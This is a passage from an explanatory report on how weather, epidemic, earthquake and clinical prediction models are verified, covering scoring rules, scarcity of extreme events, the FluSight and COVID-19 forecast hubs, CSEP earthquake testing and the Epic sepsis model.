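Public scoring works less well for comparing the models behind the forecasts, because each developer may report different quantities, regions and years. WMO lead centres have long gathered scores from the main forecasting centres, calculated by a common procedure. After the October 2025 workshop on evaluating learned models, researchers planned a broader comparison, the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP). According to WMO, the project will test learned and physics-based models on a shared global dataset. Besides ordinary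 scores, the tests are to cover physical consistency, extreme events, tropical cyclones and performance in particular regions. The researchers also aim to keep training data out of the tests. They expected to begin publishing results in June 2026, and the work is meant to support future WMO verification standards.

The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) is developing a similar service for people who have to choose a model, such as insurers, forecast centres, infrastructure operators and government officials. NCAR's *BEACON* describes side-by-side evaluations of learned and physics-based models. The service uses METplus, verification software that many forecast centres already run, so users should be able to reproduce the results.

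NSF NCAR argues that no independent benchmark yet shows which learned models are ready for real decisions. If so, even in weather forecasting, where so much data is open, learned models have been approved before an outside body could say which were good enough. NCAR's benchmark, BEACON, is still in development. NCAR also builds weather models, so BEACON's independence will depend partly on how it evaluates them.

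### Where the conditions are weaker

These conditions do not hold equally well everywhere. An analysis tends to be biased towards the model that produced it, and the bias is worst where there are few instruments. Where there are no observations nearby to correct the model's short forecast, the analysis is the same as that forecast. If the model is 2 °C too warm there, the analysis will be too, and the error won't show up in the model's score.

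Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, rescored forecasts for 2020 from six learned models by country, region and national income, to find differences that a global average would hide. They used two standard quantities, the temperature about 1.5 km up and a measure of pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere. At 12 hours ahead, four of the six models did worst, or almost exactly tied for worst, in low-income countries. But from 48 hours onwards, every model had larger errors in richer countries.

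This doesn't mean that poorer countries get better forecasts after two days. Many of them are in the tropics, where these quantities usually vary less from day to day, so even a poor forecast can have a small error. Suppose temperature typically varies by 1.5 °C around its average in a tropical country and by 5 °C in a European one, and a model's RMSE is 1.2 °C in the first and 2.5 °C in the second. Relative to always forecasting the average, its skill is

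$$1 - \left(\frac{1.2}{1.5}\right)^2 = 0.36 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \left(\frac{2.5}{5}\right)^2 = 0.75$$

so the model is much more useful in Europe despite its larger errors there. Masi and Balestriero compared errors, not skill. They also used ERA5 as ground truth, and all six models had trained on ERA5. Their results are good evidence that accuracy varies by place, but they can't show how well the models forecast the weather that people in poorly observed countries actually experienced.

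WP-MIP plans to emphasize Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions. Better scoring methods will help, but they can't replace missing measurements. A service in a country with few stations should be more cautious about adopting a model on the strength of its global scores. Even a modest number of local stations, kept out of the analysis, would give the service an independent check.

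Predictions of the damage that weather causes are also harder to check, because a warning can change how many people are in a storm's path without changing the storm. Masi and Balestriero cite evidence that more accurate forecasts of extreme heat reduce deaths. Suppose a service predicts that a heatwave will kill 40 people, the city opens cooling centres, and 15 people die. The prediction may have been far too high, or the warning may have saved 25 lives. The service can check its temperature forecast against a thermometer, but to check the predicted deaths, it would have to estimate how many people would have died without the warning.

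## How far can checking go for rare and extreme weather?

It rains somewhere every day, so a weather service can test its rain forecasts on thousands of cases a month. Tornadoes, record heat and the strongest hurricanes are much rarer, and they are the events people most need warnings about. A service may have only a few dozen cases of these events to test a model on, and a learned model's training data may contain nothing like them.

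### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884 J. P. Finley published the results of an experimental programme of tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States. He reported that more than 95% were correct, and within six months three papers had appeared on his method, according to Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*. His results were:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
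| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. But someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right on 2,752, or 98.2%. Nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were for occasions when there was no tornado.

Three common measures leave out those 2,680 occasions:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}} = \frac{28}{51} = 55\%$$

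$$\text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}} = \frac{72}{100} = 72\%$$

$$\text{critical success index} = \frac{28}{28+23+72} = 23\%$$

The critical success index is the same measure as the threat score that the WPC used for rain. Never forecasting a tornado would score zero on it, and always forecasting one would score only 1.8%, even though it would catch every tornado. Finley's forecasts did contain information, since a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts but fewer than 1% of the others. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives them a skill score of 36%, on a scale where random guessing scores zero.

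These measures are less precise than the 2,803 forecasts might suggest, because the hit rate depends on only 51 tornadoes. Even if the tornadoes were independent, the hit rate's standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so Finley's long-run hit rate could plausibly be from 41% to 69%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,500 tornadoes.

### The forecaster's dilemma

If a weather service judges models only by asking which ones predicted the disasters that happened, as people naturally do after a disaster, it rewards models that predict disaster all the time. Someone who always forecast a tornado would have caught all 51 tornadoes in Finley's data. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem the *Forecaster's Dilemma*, because forecasters have to choose between saying what they believe and saying what will score well.

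Suppose a town's temperature record is 40 °C, and each day has a 10% chance of reaching 42 °C and a 90% chance of reaching 34 °C. One forecaster predicts the average, 34.8 °C, every day, and another predicts 42 °C every day. On days that break the record, the first is 7.2 °C too low and the second is exactly right. Over all days, the first has a mean squared error of 5.76 and the second has one of 57.6.

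A threshold-weighted score avoids this by counting every day but ignoring differences below a threshold chosen in advance. For the CRPS, the service raises every forecast and observed value below 40 °C to 40 °C, then calculates the score as usual. If the day reaches 34 °C, a forecast of 36 °C is scored as having no error, and a forecast of 42 °C is scored as 2 °C too high.

| Forecast | Score on record days | Score on other days | Average |
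|---|---|---|---|
| Always 42 °C | 0 | 2 | 1.80 |
| Always 34 °C | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10% chance of 42 °C, 90% chance of 34 °C | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Lower scores are better, so the honest forecast scores best, but only narrowly ahead of the one that never predicts a record. If the days were independent, about 140 of them would be needed for this difference to pass the usual 95% test, or about 1,500 if the chance of a record were 1%. A better scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the service still needs enough extreme days to test the forecasts on.

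### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of learned models on record-breaking weather, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found the most extreme values for each place and calendar month in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017, then looked for values beyond these in 2018 and 2020. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

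Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew the further the weather went past the previous record. The researchers concluded that these models have a structural problem with weather outside the range of their training data.

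But scoring only the records that happened favours models that predict records often. Zhang and colleagues recognised this, and found that HRES also did better when they selected cases by the forecast instead. Biegert and colleagues, who include Zhang, then repeated the comparison for 2022 with several scores. The table uses their figures to compare HRES with Aurora on forecasts one to ten days ahead. The critical success index is calculated from their other figures.

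| Record | Model | Records missed | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 27% |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 24% |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 36% |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 32% |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 23% |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 9% |

HRES caught more of the records than the learned models did, but about two thirds of the heat records it predicted did not happen. It had the smallest errors on observed records, but the learned models generally did better on a threshold-weighted squared error. That score isn't neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. On the critical success index, which counts false alarms and misses equally, HRES is slightly ahead for heat and cold and far ahead for wind.

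Which model is better therefore depends partly on how much a false alarm costs. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies, one of which estimated the economic value of forecasts from HRES and AIFS. HRES forecasts were worth more where protection was cheap relative to the possible loss, and AIFS forecasts were worth more where it was expensive.

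Comparing single forecasts is also a problem, because training on squared error pushes a model towards the average outcome. In the example above, that average is 34.8 °C, which is 7.2 °C too low whenever the record is broken. *Beyond the record* makes the general point that even an ideal forecast of the average will look worse as the outcomes tested become more extreme. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence of failed extrapolation than they seem.

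### Do newer models close the gap?

An ensemble can include a record even if only some of its runs reach it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every run of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in every run of the physics-based ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead.

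Part of this advantage came from errors that are easy to correct. When Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physics-based ensemble using its past errors, the share of records that exceeded every run's forecast fell to 9–16%. Three days ahead, the adjustment improved the ensemble's Brier score for records by 14%, while WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the unadjusted ensemble. WeatherNext 2 still beat the adjusted ensemble, but by much less than it beat the unadjusted one.

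Checking is also hard because datasets disagree about which records happened. ECMWF's operational analyses contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used the operational analyses as ground truth, the learned ensembles were clearly better than the physics-based ensemble, but the results were mixed with ERA5. The learned ensembles were also better at 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were hotter than all their runs, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

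*Beyond the record* tested four learned ensembles on heat well beyond the old records. Its most extreme threshold was two standard deviations above the record, with the standard deviation measuring how much each month's highest temperature varied from year to year. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 55–62% better than the physics-based ensemble's. But only 28 observed cases passed this threshold, and some may have come from the same heatwave. For three of the four learned ensembles, the whole gain came from fewer or weaker false alarms. Those three did worse than the physics-based ensemble on the 28 cases.

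The newer models have narrowed or closed the gap for record heat, but the evidence for record wind is much less favourable. For wind, most of the learned ensembles lost their advantage at the most extreme thresholds and longer forecast ranges.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

Record-breaking weather in one place may be ordinary somewhere else, so a learned model's training data may include similar events even if none happened locally. Researchers can test what a model does without such examples by removing them from its training data.

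Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet without any examples in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which roughly corresponds to a category 3 cyclone or stronger. This removed 25% of the examples. For comparison, they trained one version on all the examples and another with a random 25% removed but all the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested it on 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

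The two versions trained on strong cyclones forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, though the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, while in the real storms it fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast started with an already strong storm, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. The smaller amount of training data was not to blame, as shown by the version trained with data removed at random.

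All three versions scored similarly on global weather, so a service relying on those scores would not have noticed the problem. They also predicted the storms' tracks about equally well, because the winds that steer storms are not rare. DeepMind's strong hurricane track results in 2025 and 2026 are therefore little evidence of whether its model could predict a storm more intense than any it had trained on.

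In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. FGN forecast location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, but its peak winds were still too weak. Its training data included strong cyclones, so the study doesn't show how it would perform without them. Sun and colleagues expect their result to apply to other learned models, but they tested only one early model. Repeating their experiment with a newer ensemble would be a much better test of whether the problem remains.

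More encouragingly, when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model could still predict some intense storms in that region. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on everything. Similarly, Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and AIFS predicted Dubai's extreme rain of 2024 up to eight days ahead. The rain was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region, but similar events had happened elsewhere.

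### Testing with too few cases

One response to a shortage of cases is to collect them in a shared catalogue. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) contains cases from 2020 to 2024 of heatwaves, major freezes, severe thunderstorm days, atmospheric rivers (long bands of very moist air) and 98 tropical cyclones, all of which made landfall. Where possible, it uses station measurements and storm reports as ground truth. Because everyone uses the same cases, developers can't pick only the ones their model handled well.

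The cases can also reveal specific weaknesses. In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021, AIFS was the only learned model to predict the highest temperature better than HRES at all forecast ranges. No learned model beat HRES on the warmest night, which matters because people need cooler nights to recover from the heat.

A catalogue can't show how often a model will miss an event or raise a false alarm in daily use, because its cases were chosen partly from news reports and disaster lists. Extreme Weather Bench adds "marginal" days to limit the forecaster's dilemma. For temperature, however, these days fall between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which is too close to normal to show whether a model wrongly predicts a record on a day that is merely hot. Some recent models were also trained on data from 2020 to 2024, so their training data may include the cases.

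Another option is to pool cases from many regions. Bröcker and colleagues note that some extremes, such as tropical cyclones, are rare in any one place but fairly common worldwide. Pooling gives a more precise average, but many of the cases can come from the same event. If a typical heatwave broke records at 1,000 combinations of place and time, the 162,751 heat records of 2020 would come from only about 160 heatwaves. A pooled score can also hide regional differences. In one comparison reviewed by Messori and colleagues, learned models did better than HRES on extreme temperatures in the tropics but worse at higher latitudes.

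Forecasts can be checked for physical plausibility without an observed outcome. Above the lowest layer of air in a tropical cyclone, the pressure pushing air inwards should roughly balance the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found this balance in ERA5, but FourCastNet's forecasts lacked it within about 200 km of the storm centre. The version trained on strong cyclones failed the check too, though it predicted their strengthening fairly well. A forecast storm can also be physically plausible but too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN reproduced the usual relationship between wind and pressure once they allowed for its errors in storm strength. Passing these checks therefore doesn't establish that a forecast will be accurate.

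Researchers can also simulate storms that have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, it turned towards the US East Coast as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms are useful for testing evacuation plans but not for measuring a model's accuracy, because there is no real outcome to compare its forecast with, and two models that agree about an invented storm may both be wrong.

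Since none of these methods can replace missing cases, a service has good reason to keep its physics-based model for extremes. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers behind the 2018 and 2020 tests, told Carbon Brief in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that the results were a "warning shot" against replacing such models too quickly. The two kinds of model can also work together. Messori and colleagues describe a test on the July 2023 floods in northern China, in which a regional physics-based model predicted rainfall of 400 mm. Its forecasts were useful three days ahead when NOAA's GFS supplied the surrounding weather, and 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied it.

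## What happened when epidemic and earthquake forecasters adopted these methods?

Weather services have too few test cases mainly for extreme weather. Epidemic and earthquake forecasters have this problem much more often, yet they have adopted much of the same practice. Teams commit to their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, and an organiser scores them all by the same rules and against the same baseline. The two fields therefore show how well these methods work when outcomes are scarcer or harder to measure.

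### FluSight and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting challenge called FluSight every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little flu. In April 2020, CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a similar project for the pandemic. Universities, companies, government agencies and individuals sent in forecasts.

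*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes the Hub's rules. Each week, teams forecast the deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks, giving 23 quantiles for each number. The 90% quantile, for example, is the number the team thinks the count has a 90% chance of not exceeding. A team with several versions of a model had to say in advance which one the Hub should score, so it could not choose the best performer afterwards. The Hub also announced whose death counts it would score forecasts against. About 6% of submissions arrived or changed more than a day after the deadline, and the Hub accepted these only if the team stated that it was fixing a coding error and had used no newer data.

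The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which have to allow for every way policy and behaviour might change. Otherwise, a team whose forecast failed could say it had assumed there would be no lockdown. Most models still relied on such assumptions, but the Hub scored them all against what happened.

### Scoring a range

FluSight's early scoring could reward teams for overstating their confidence. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes a score for forecasts of the week in which flu would peak, which was the logarithm of the total probability that a team gave to the correct week and the weeks on either side. Including the neighbouring weeks made the score improper, meaning that a team could expect to score better by reporting probabilities it didn't believe. Suppose a team believes the peak has a 50% chance of coming in week 10 and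 a 25% chance each of coming in weeks 9 and 11. Reporting those probabilities would earn it $\ln 1 = 0$, the best possible score, if the peak came in week 10, but only $\ln 0.75 = -0.29$ if it came a week earlier or later. If the team instead claimed to be certain of week 10, it would score 0 in all three cases.

Both projects now use the weighted interval score (WIS), which is proper. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that the logarithmic score needs a complete probability distribution, while many epidemic forecasts give only a set of ranges. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

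$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside the range})$$

The first term penalises wide ranges, and the second penalises misses, more heavily if the team was more confident. The WIS combines $K$ ranges with the error of the median forecast $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

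With many ranges, it comes close to the CRPS. Suppose two teams both have a median forecast of 50 deaths, and each gives only a 50% range. Lower scores are better:

| 50% range | WIS if 30 people die | WIS if 50 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| 25 to 75 | 15.0 | 8.3 |

The cautious team does slightly better when the forecast is wrong and much worse when it is right.

The baseline in both projects predicts that next week's count will equal last week's, with a range based on past week-to-week changes. Organisers divide a model's WIS by the baseline's, adjusting for how difficult the model's forecasts were, so a relative score below 1 means it beat the baseline.

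### How accurate were the forecasts?

Beating the baseline was harder than it sounds. The table combines results from Cramer and colleagues; *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024); and CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. It counts only the models that outside teams submitted regularly. The ensemble is the organisers' weekly combination of those models.

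| Forecasts | Outside models that beat the baseline | Ensemble's relative score |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, April 2020 – October 2021 | 17 of 26 | 0.61 |
| Flu hospital admissions, 2021–22 | 5 of 21 | 0.82 |
| Flu hospital admissions, 2022–23 | 11 of 16 | 0.77 |
| Flu hospital admissions, 2023–24 | 19 of 28 | 0.74 |
| Flu hospital admissions, 2024–25 | – | 0.60 |

The last two ensemble scores are calculated from state-level results in Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. The evaluations cover different weeks and differ somewhat in method, so the flu scores are not good evidence of steady improvement. The poor results in 2021–22 were probably due partly to a new target, hospital admissions, for which teams had little past data.

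For most of this period, the ensemble simply took the median of the teams' submitted values for each quantile. It made the best COVID-19 forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. In the 2023–24 flu season, it beat 27 of the 28 outside models. This consistency is valuable to a health agency, which can't know which model will do best next week.

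COVID-19 forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead. The baseline's error grew even faster, so 19 models beat it at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week. A model can therefore gain skill relative to the baseline while its forecasts become less useful.

The forecasts were worst when the trend changed. Models predicted too few COVID-19 deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In late November 2022, as flu surged, the FluSight ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% ranges contained the outcome in only 29% of the states and territories. For four-week-ahead forecasts, the figure fell to 15% in the worst week. Combining models probably makes these errors worse. If models agree that a sharp peak is coming but disagree about the week, their median is a lower, flatter curve, like the blurred rain forecasts of learned weather models.

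Hospitals most need forecasts in these weeks, but Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring models on them alone would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, because it could reward models that always predict sudden changes. FluSight instead added an experimental forecast of whether admissions would rise or fall, which may be easier to get right than the exact number.

### Is epidemic forecasting messier?

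*Epidemic forecasting is messier than weather forecasting* (Moran and colleagues, 2016) argues that the two fields share many problems, such as incomplete data and the need to communicate uncertainty, but that some differences make disease harder to forecast. The most important is human behaviour. Weather models rely on physical systems, satellites and weather stations, whereas epidemic models rely on how people interact, and the pathogen can change too. People may also change the epidemic by responding to the forecast.

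The pandemic largely supported this argument. *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, a review of the pandemic's first year, reports that no public data source measured how closely people followed health advice, and that modellers might not have known how to use such data anyway.

The other difficulty is unreliable data. *Forecasting Zoonotic Infectious Disease Response to Climate Change* (2019) describes surveillance reports that take weeks or months to appear and miss people who can't easily get care. States sometimes added a backlog of old deaths to a single week or removed deaths they had counted earlier. The Hub had to leave out 11 observations because the weekly number of deaths was negative.

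Better measurement can reduce this problem. FluSight used to forecast the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, but COVID-19 causes similar symptoms and changed when people see a doctor, so in 2021–22 FluSight switched to forecasting the number of hospital patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. That season, 94% of revisions changed a state's weekly count by fewer than ten patients, and the next season 83% did. But these counts depend on hospitals continuing to report. Mandatory hospital reporting paused on 1 May 2024, so Frutos and colleagues could not score forecasts for later dates that spring. An undated notice in CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* lists 30 states where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week.

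A learned flu model called Influpaint shows why forecasting live, before counts are corrected, is a much better test than forecasting the past. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) tested it on the 2024–25 season using the final, corrected counts up to each forecast date. Its 50% ranges contained the outcome 51% of the time, almost exactly as intended, but only 14.8% of the time in the forecasts they had submitted during that season. They kept improving the model, so the corrected data may not explain the whole difference. Without the registered forecasts, though, readers would have seen only the good result.

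Flu models also have little data to learn from. Influpaint's training set contained 20 records of real flu seasons, and its developers had to add 1,240 simulated ones. AIFS, by contrast, trained on 44 years of global weather at six-hour intervals, or about 64,000 states of the atmosphere.

### Did registered scoring help?

The best reply to Moran and colleagues is that epidemic forecasters made progress anyway. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten seasons in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* and found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast more accurately. CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Influpaint's record fits this pattern. It ranked 24th of 27 models by average WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 the next season, though only 11th that season by relative score.

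The link with experience is encouraging but not conclusive. It was statistically significant in only four seasons, and teams that forecast badly may have been more likely to drop out. There was also no comparison group of teams working without public scores. A safer conclusion is that registration stopped people from believing false claims. It showed, for example, that extra data such as records of people's movements did not guarantee a better COVID-19 forecast, and that no type of flu model was consistently best.

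Moran and colleagues claimed only that disease is harder to forecast than weather, so progress in epidemic forecasting doesn't contradict them. After more than a decade of FluSight, the ensemble still forecasts the start of a flu season poorly.

FluSight was still running in November 2026. CDC also publishes a combined outlook each August for flu, COVID-19 and RSV (another respiratory virus), and checks it afterwards. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the overall peak was within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected, which an agency scoring only the total would have missed.

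### The earthquake testing collaboratory

Earthquake forecasters have nearly the opposite problem. Their forecasts do not affect earthquakes, and instruments record the outcome, but large earthquakes are rare.

In 2001 a group of seismologists began work on Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) for California. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) explains that the group encouraged rival models because it expected to learn more from competition than from a single consensus model. The first test covered 2006 to 2011, and the models could use only data from before 2006. RELM grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), a global project that keeps a register of models, supplies standard earthquake data and publishes the rules for testing.

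This is prospective testing, in which the earthquakes happen after the forecast. Seismologists also use retrospective tests on earthquakes the modellers may already know about. Pseudo-prospective tests fall between the two, because the model forecasts past earthquakes using only earlier data, much as weather services do with re-forecasts. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) treats prospective or pseudo-prospective testing as essential for judging whether a model is useful in practice.

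Anyone who believes a signal warns of earthquakes has to show that it improves on a baseline, which is a standard model of how often earthquakes normally occur. *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013) measures the improvement as a probability gain, the chance of a large earthquake given the signal divided by the chance without it. If the normal chance is 1 in 100,000 per day, a signal with a gain of 100 raises it to 1 in 1,000. This would be an impressive scientific result, but if a city evacuated every time the signal appeared, the evacuation would nearly always be unnecessary.

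CSEP's main tests compare the probabilities that models gave to the earthquakes that occurred. Suppose one model expects three earthquakes of at least magnitude 6 in a region over five years, another expects six, and four happen. If earthquakes occur independently, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{e^{-3}\,3^4}{e^{-6}\,6^4} = \frac{e^3}{2^4} \approx 1.26$$

A ratio of 1.26 to 1 in favour of the first model is almost no evidence. If earthquakes continued at the same rate, it would take fifty years to reach about 10 to 1. Real tests gain some information by also comparing where the models forecast earthquakes, but lose some because aftershocks mean that the events are not independent.

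Smaller earthquakes provide evidence faster. Earthquakes of at least magnitude 5 are roughly ten times as common as those of at least magnitude 6, so in this example five years of them could also give odds of about 10 to 1. But the better model for moderate earthquakes may not be better for destructive ones, just as a weather model can be good at predicting hurricane tracks and poor at predicting intensity.

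CSEP's experiment in Italy faced the same shortage. It began on 1 August 2009, and in the first round researchers submitted 18 forecasts covering the next five or ten years. Before those periods had passed, *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) checked 12 of the forecasts against two catalogues of past Italian earthquakes. Such a check can expose a model that is inconsistent with history, but it can't replace the prospective test, because the modellers could have used that history to build their models. The paper also highlighted the trade-off between keeping the experiment short and getting a reliable result.

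Better statistics can help a little. Molchan (2011), in *On the Testing of Seismicity Models*, argued that CSEP could test models more efficiently by dividing place and magnitude more coarsely, or by comparing broader features of where earthquakes occur. Larger areas each contain more earthquakes, but testers then learn less about which town is at risk.

### What transferred

Registration, baselines and common scores transferred to both epidemic and earthquake forecasting. The main requirements were that forecasters agree on rules and that somebody run the system. These methods have also spread within epidemic forecasting. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) describes a European hub, launched in 2023, that covers 26 countries.

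CSEP's earthquake tests use fixed models, while the COVID-19 Hub fixed each week's forecasts but let teams change their models between weeks. A good record in the Hub is so evidence about a team and its methods, and only indirectly about its current model. Someone deciding whether to approve a particular learned system would need something closer to CSEP's rule that models stay fixed, or a new test after each important change.

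Earthquake and epidemic forecasters only partly had the stable outcome data that weather forecasters have. Earthquake forecasters can agree on an earthquake catalogue, although Italy had more than one. Epidemic forecasters depend on reporting systems that can change mid-season.

Adopting these methods did not give either field weather forecasting's statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference between models. The shortfall is obvious for large earthquakes but easier to miss for flu, because a model that covers every state can make about 6,000 forecasts in a season. But many of those forecasts succeed or fail together, since one national wave affects most states. *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, a study of COVID-19 models, warns that a model may look good because it happened to get one peak right. It recommends using thousands of test points, but even thousands may not be enough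 if they all come from one season.

Suppose, pessimistically, that each season counts as one independent case. If two models are equally good, one will still outscore the other five seasons in a row about 6% of the time. A model would have to win six in a row to pass the usual 95% test, and few teams leave a model unchanged for that long. The three-month AIFS comparison, by contrast, could contain about 60 independent cases.

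Frutos and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to improve the FluSight ensemble by giving more weight to models that had recently done well. For national forecasts, a version based on performance over the previous two weeks had more than twice the error of the simple median in 2022–23, about the same error in 2023–24 and 20% less in 2024–25. Other versions also did better in some seasons and worse in others. They concluded that the simple median may be the best choice until one weighting method proves consistently better. For now, CDC has good reason to keep an ensemble that doesn't favor any model.

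## What can medicine take from weather practice?

A large hospital can treat thousands of patients a month, so hospitals don't share the earthquake forecasters' shortage of cases. But their predictions can be difficult to check against outcomes, because doctors who act on a prediction may change what happens next, and some diseases take years to appear. Medicine has its own versions of scoring, parallel runs and human review, but these two problems limit what each can prove.

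### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital software, released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

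Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients, so an alert was weak evidence of sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

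Epic and Michigan got such different results largely because they used different ground truth. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. Weather models get a similar advantage when a service scores them against an analysis that shares their errors.

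The sepsis model's performance at one hospital was also a poor guide to its performance at another. Tests of Epic's first version at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The old version ran silently in the background, and the new one performed better in all four. The table shows the new version's results with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

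| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Flagged visits with sepsis | Alert level (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 37 |
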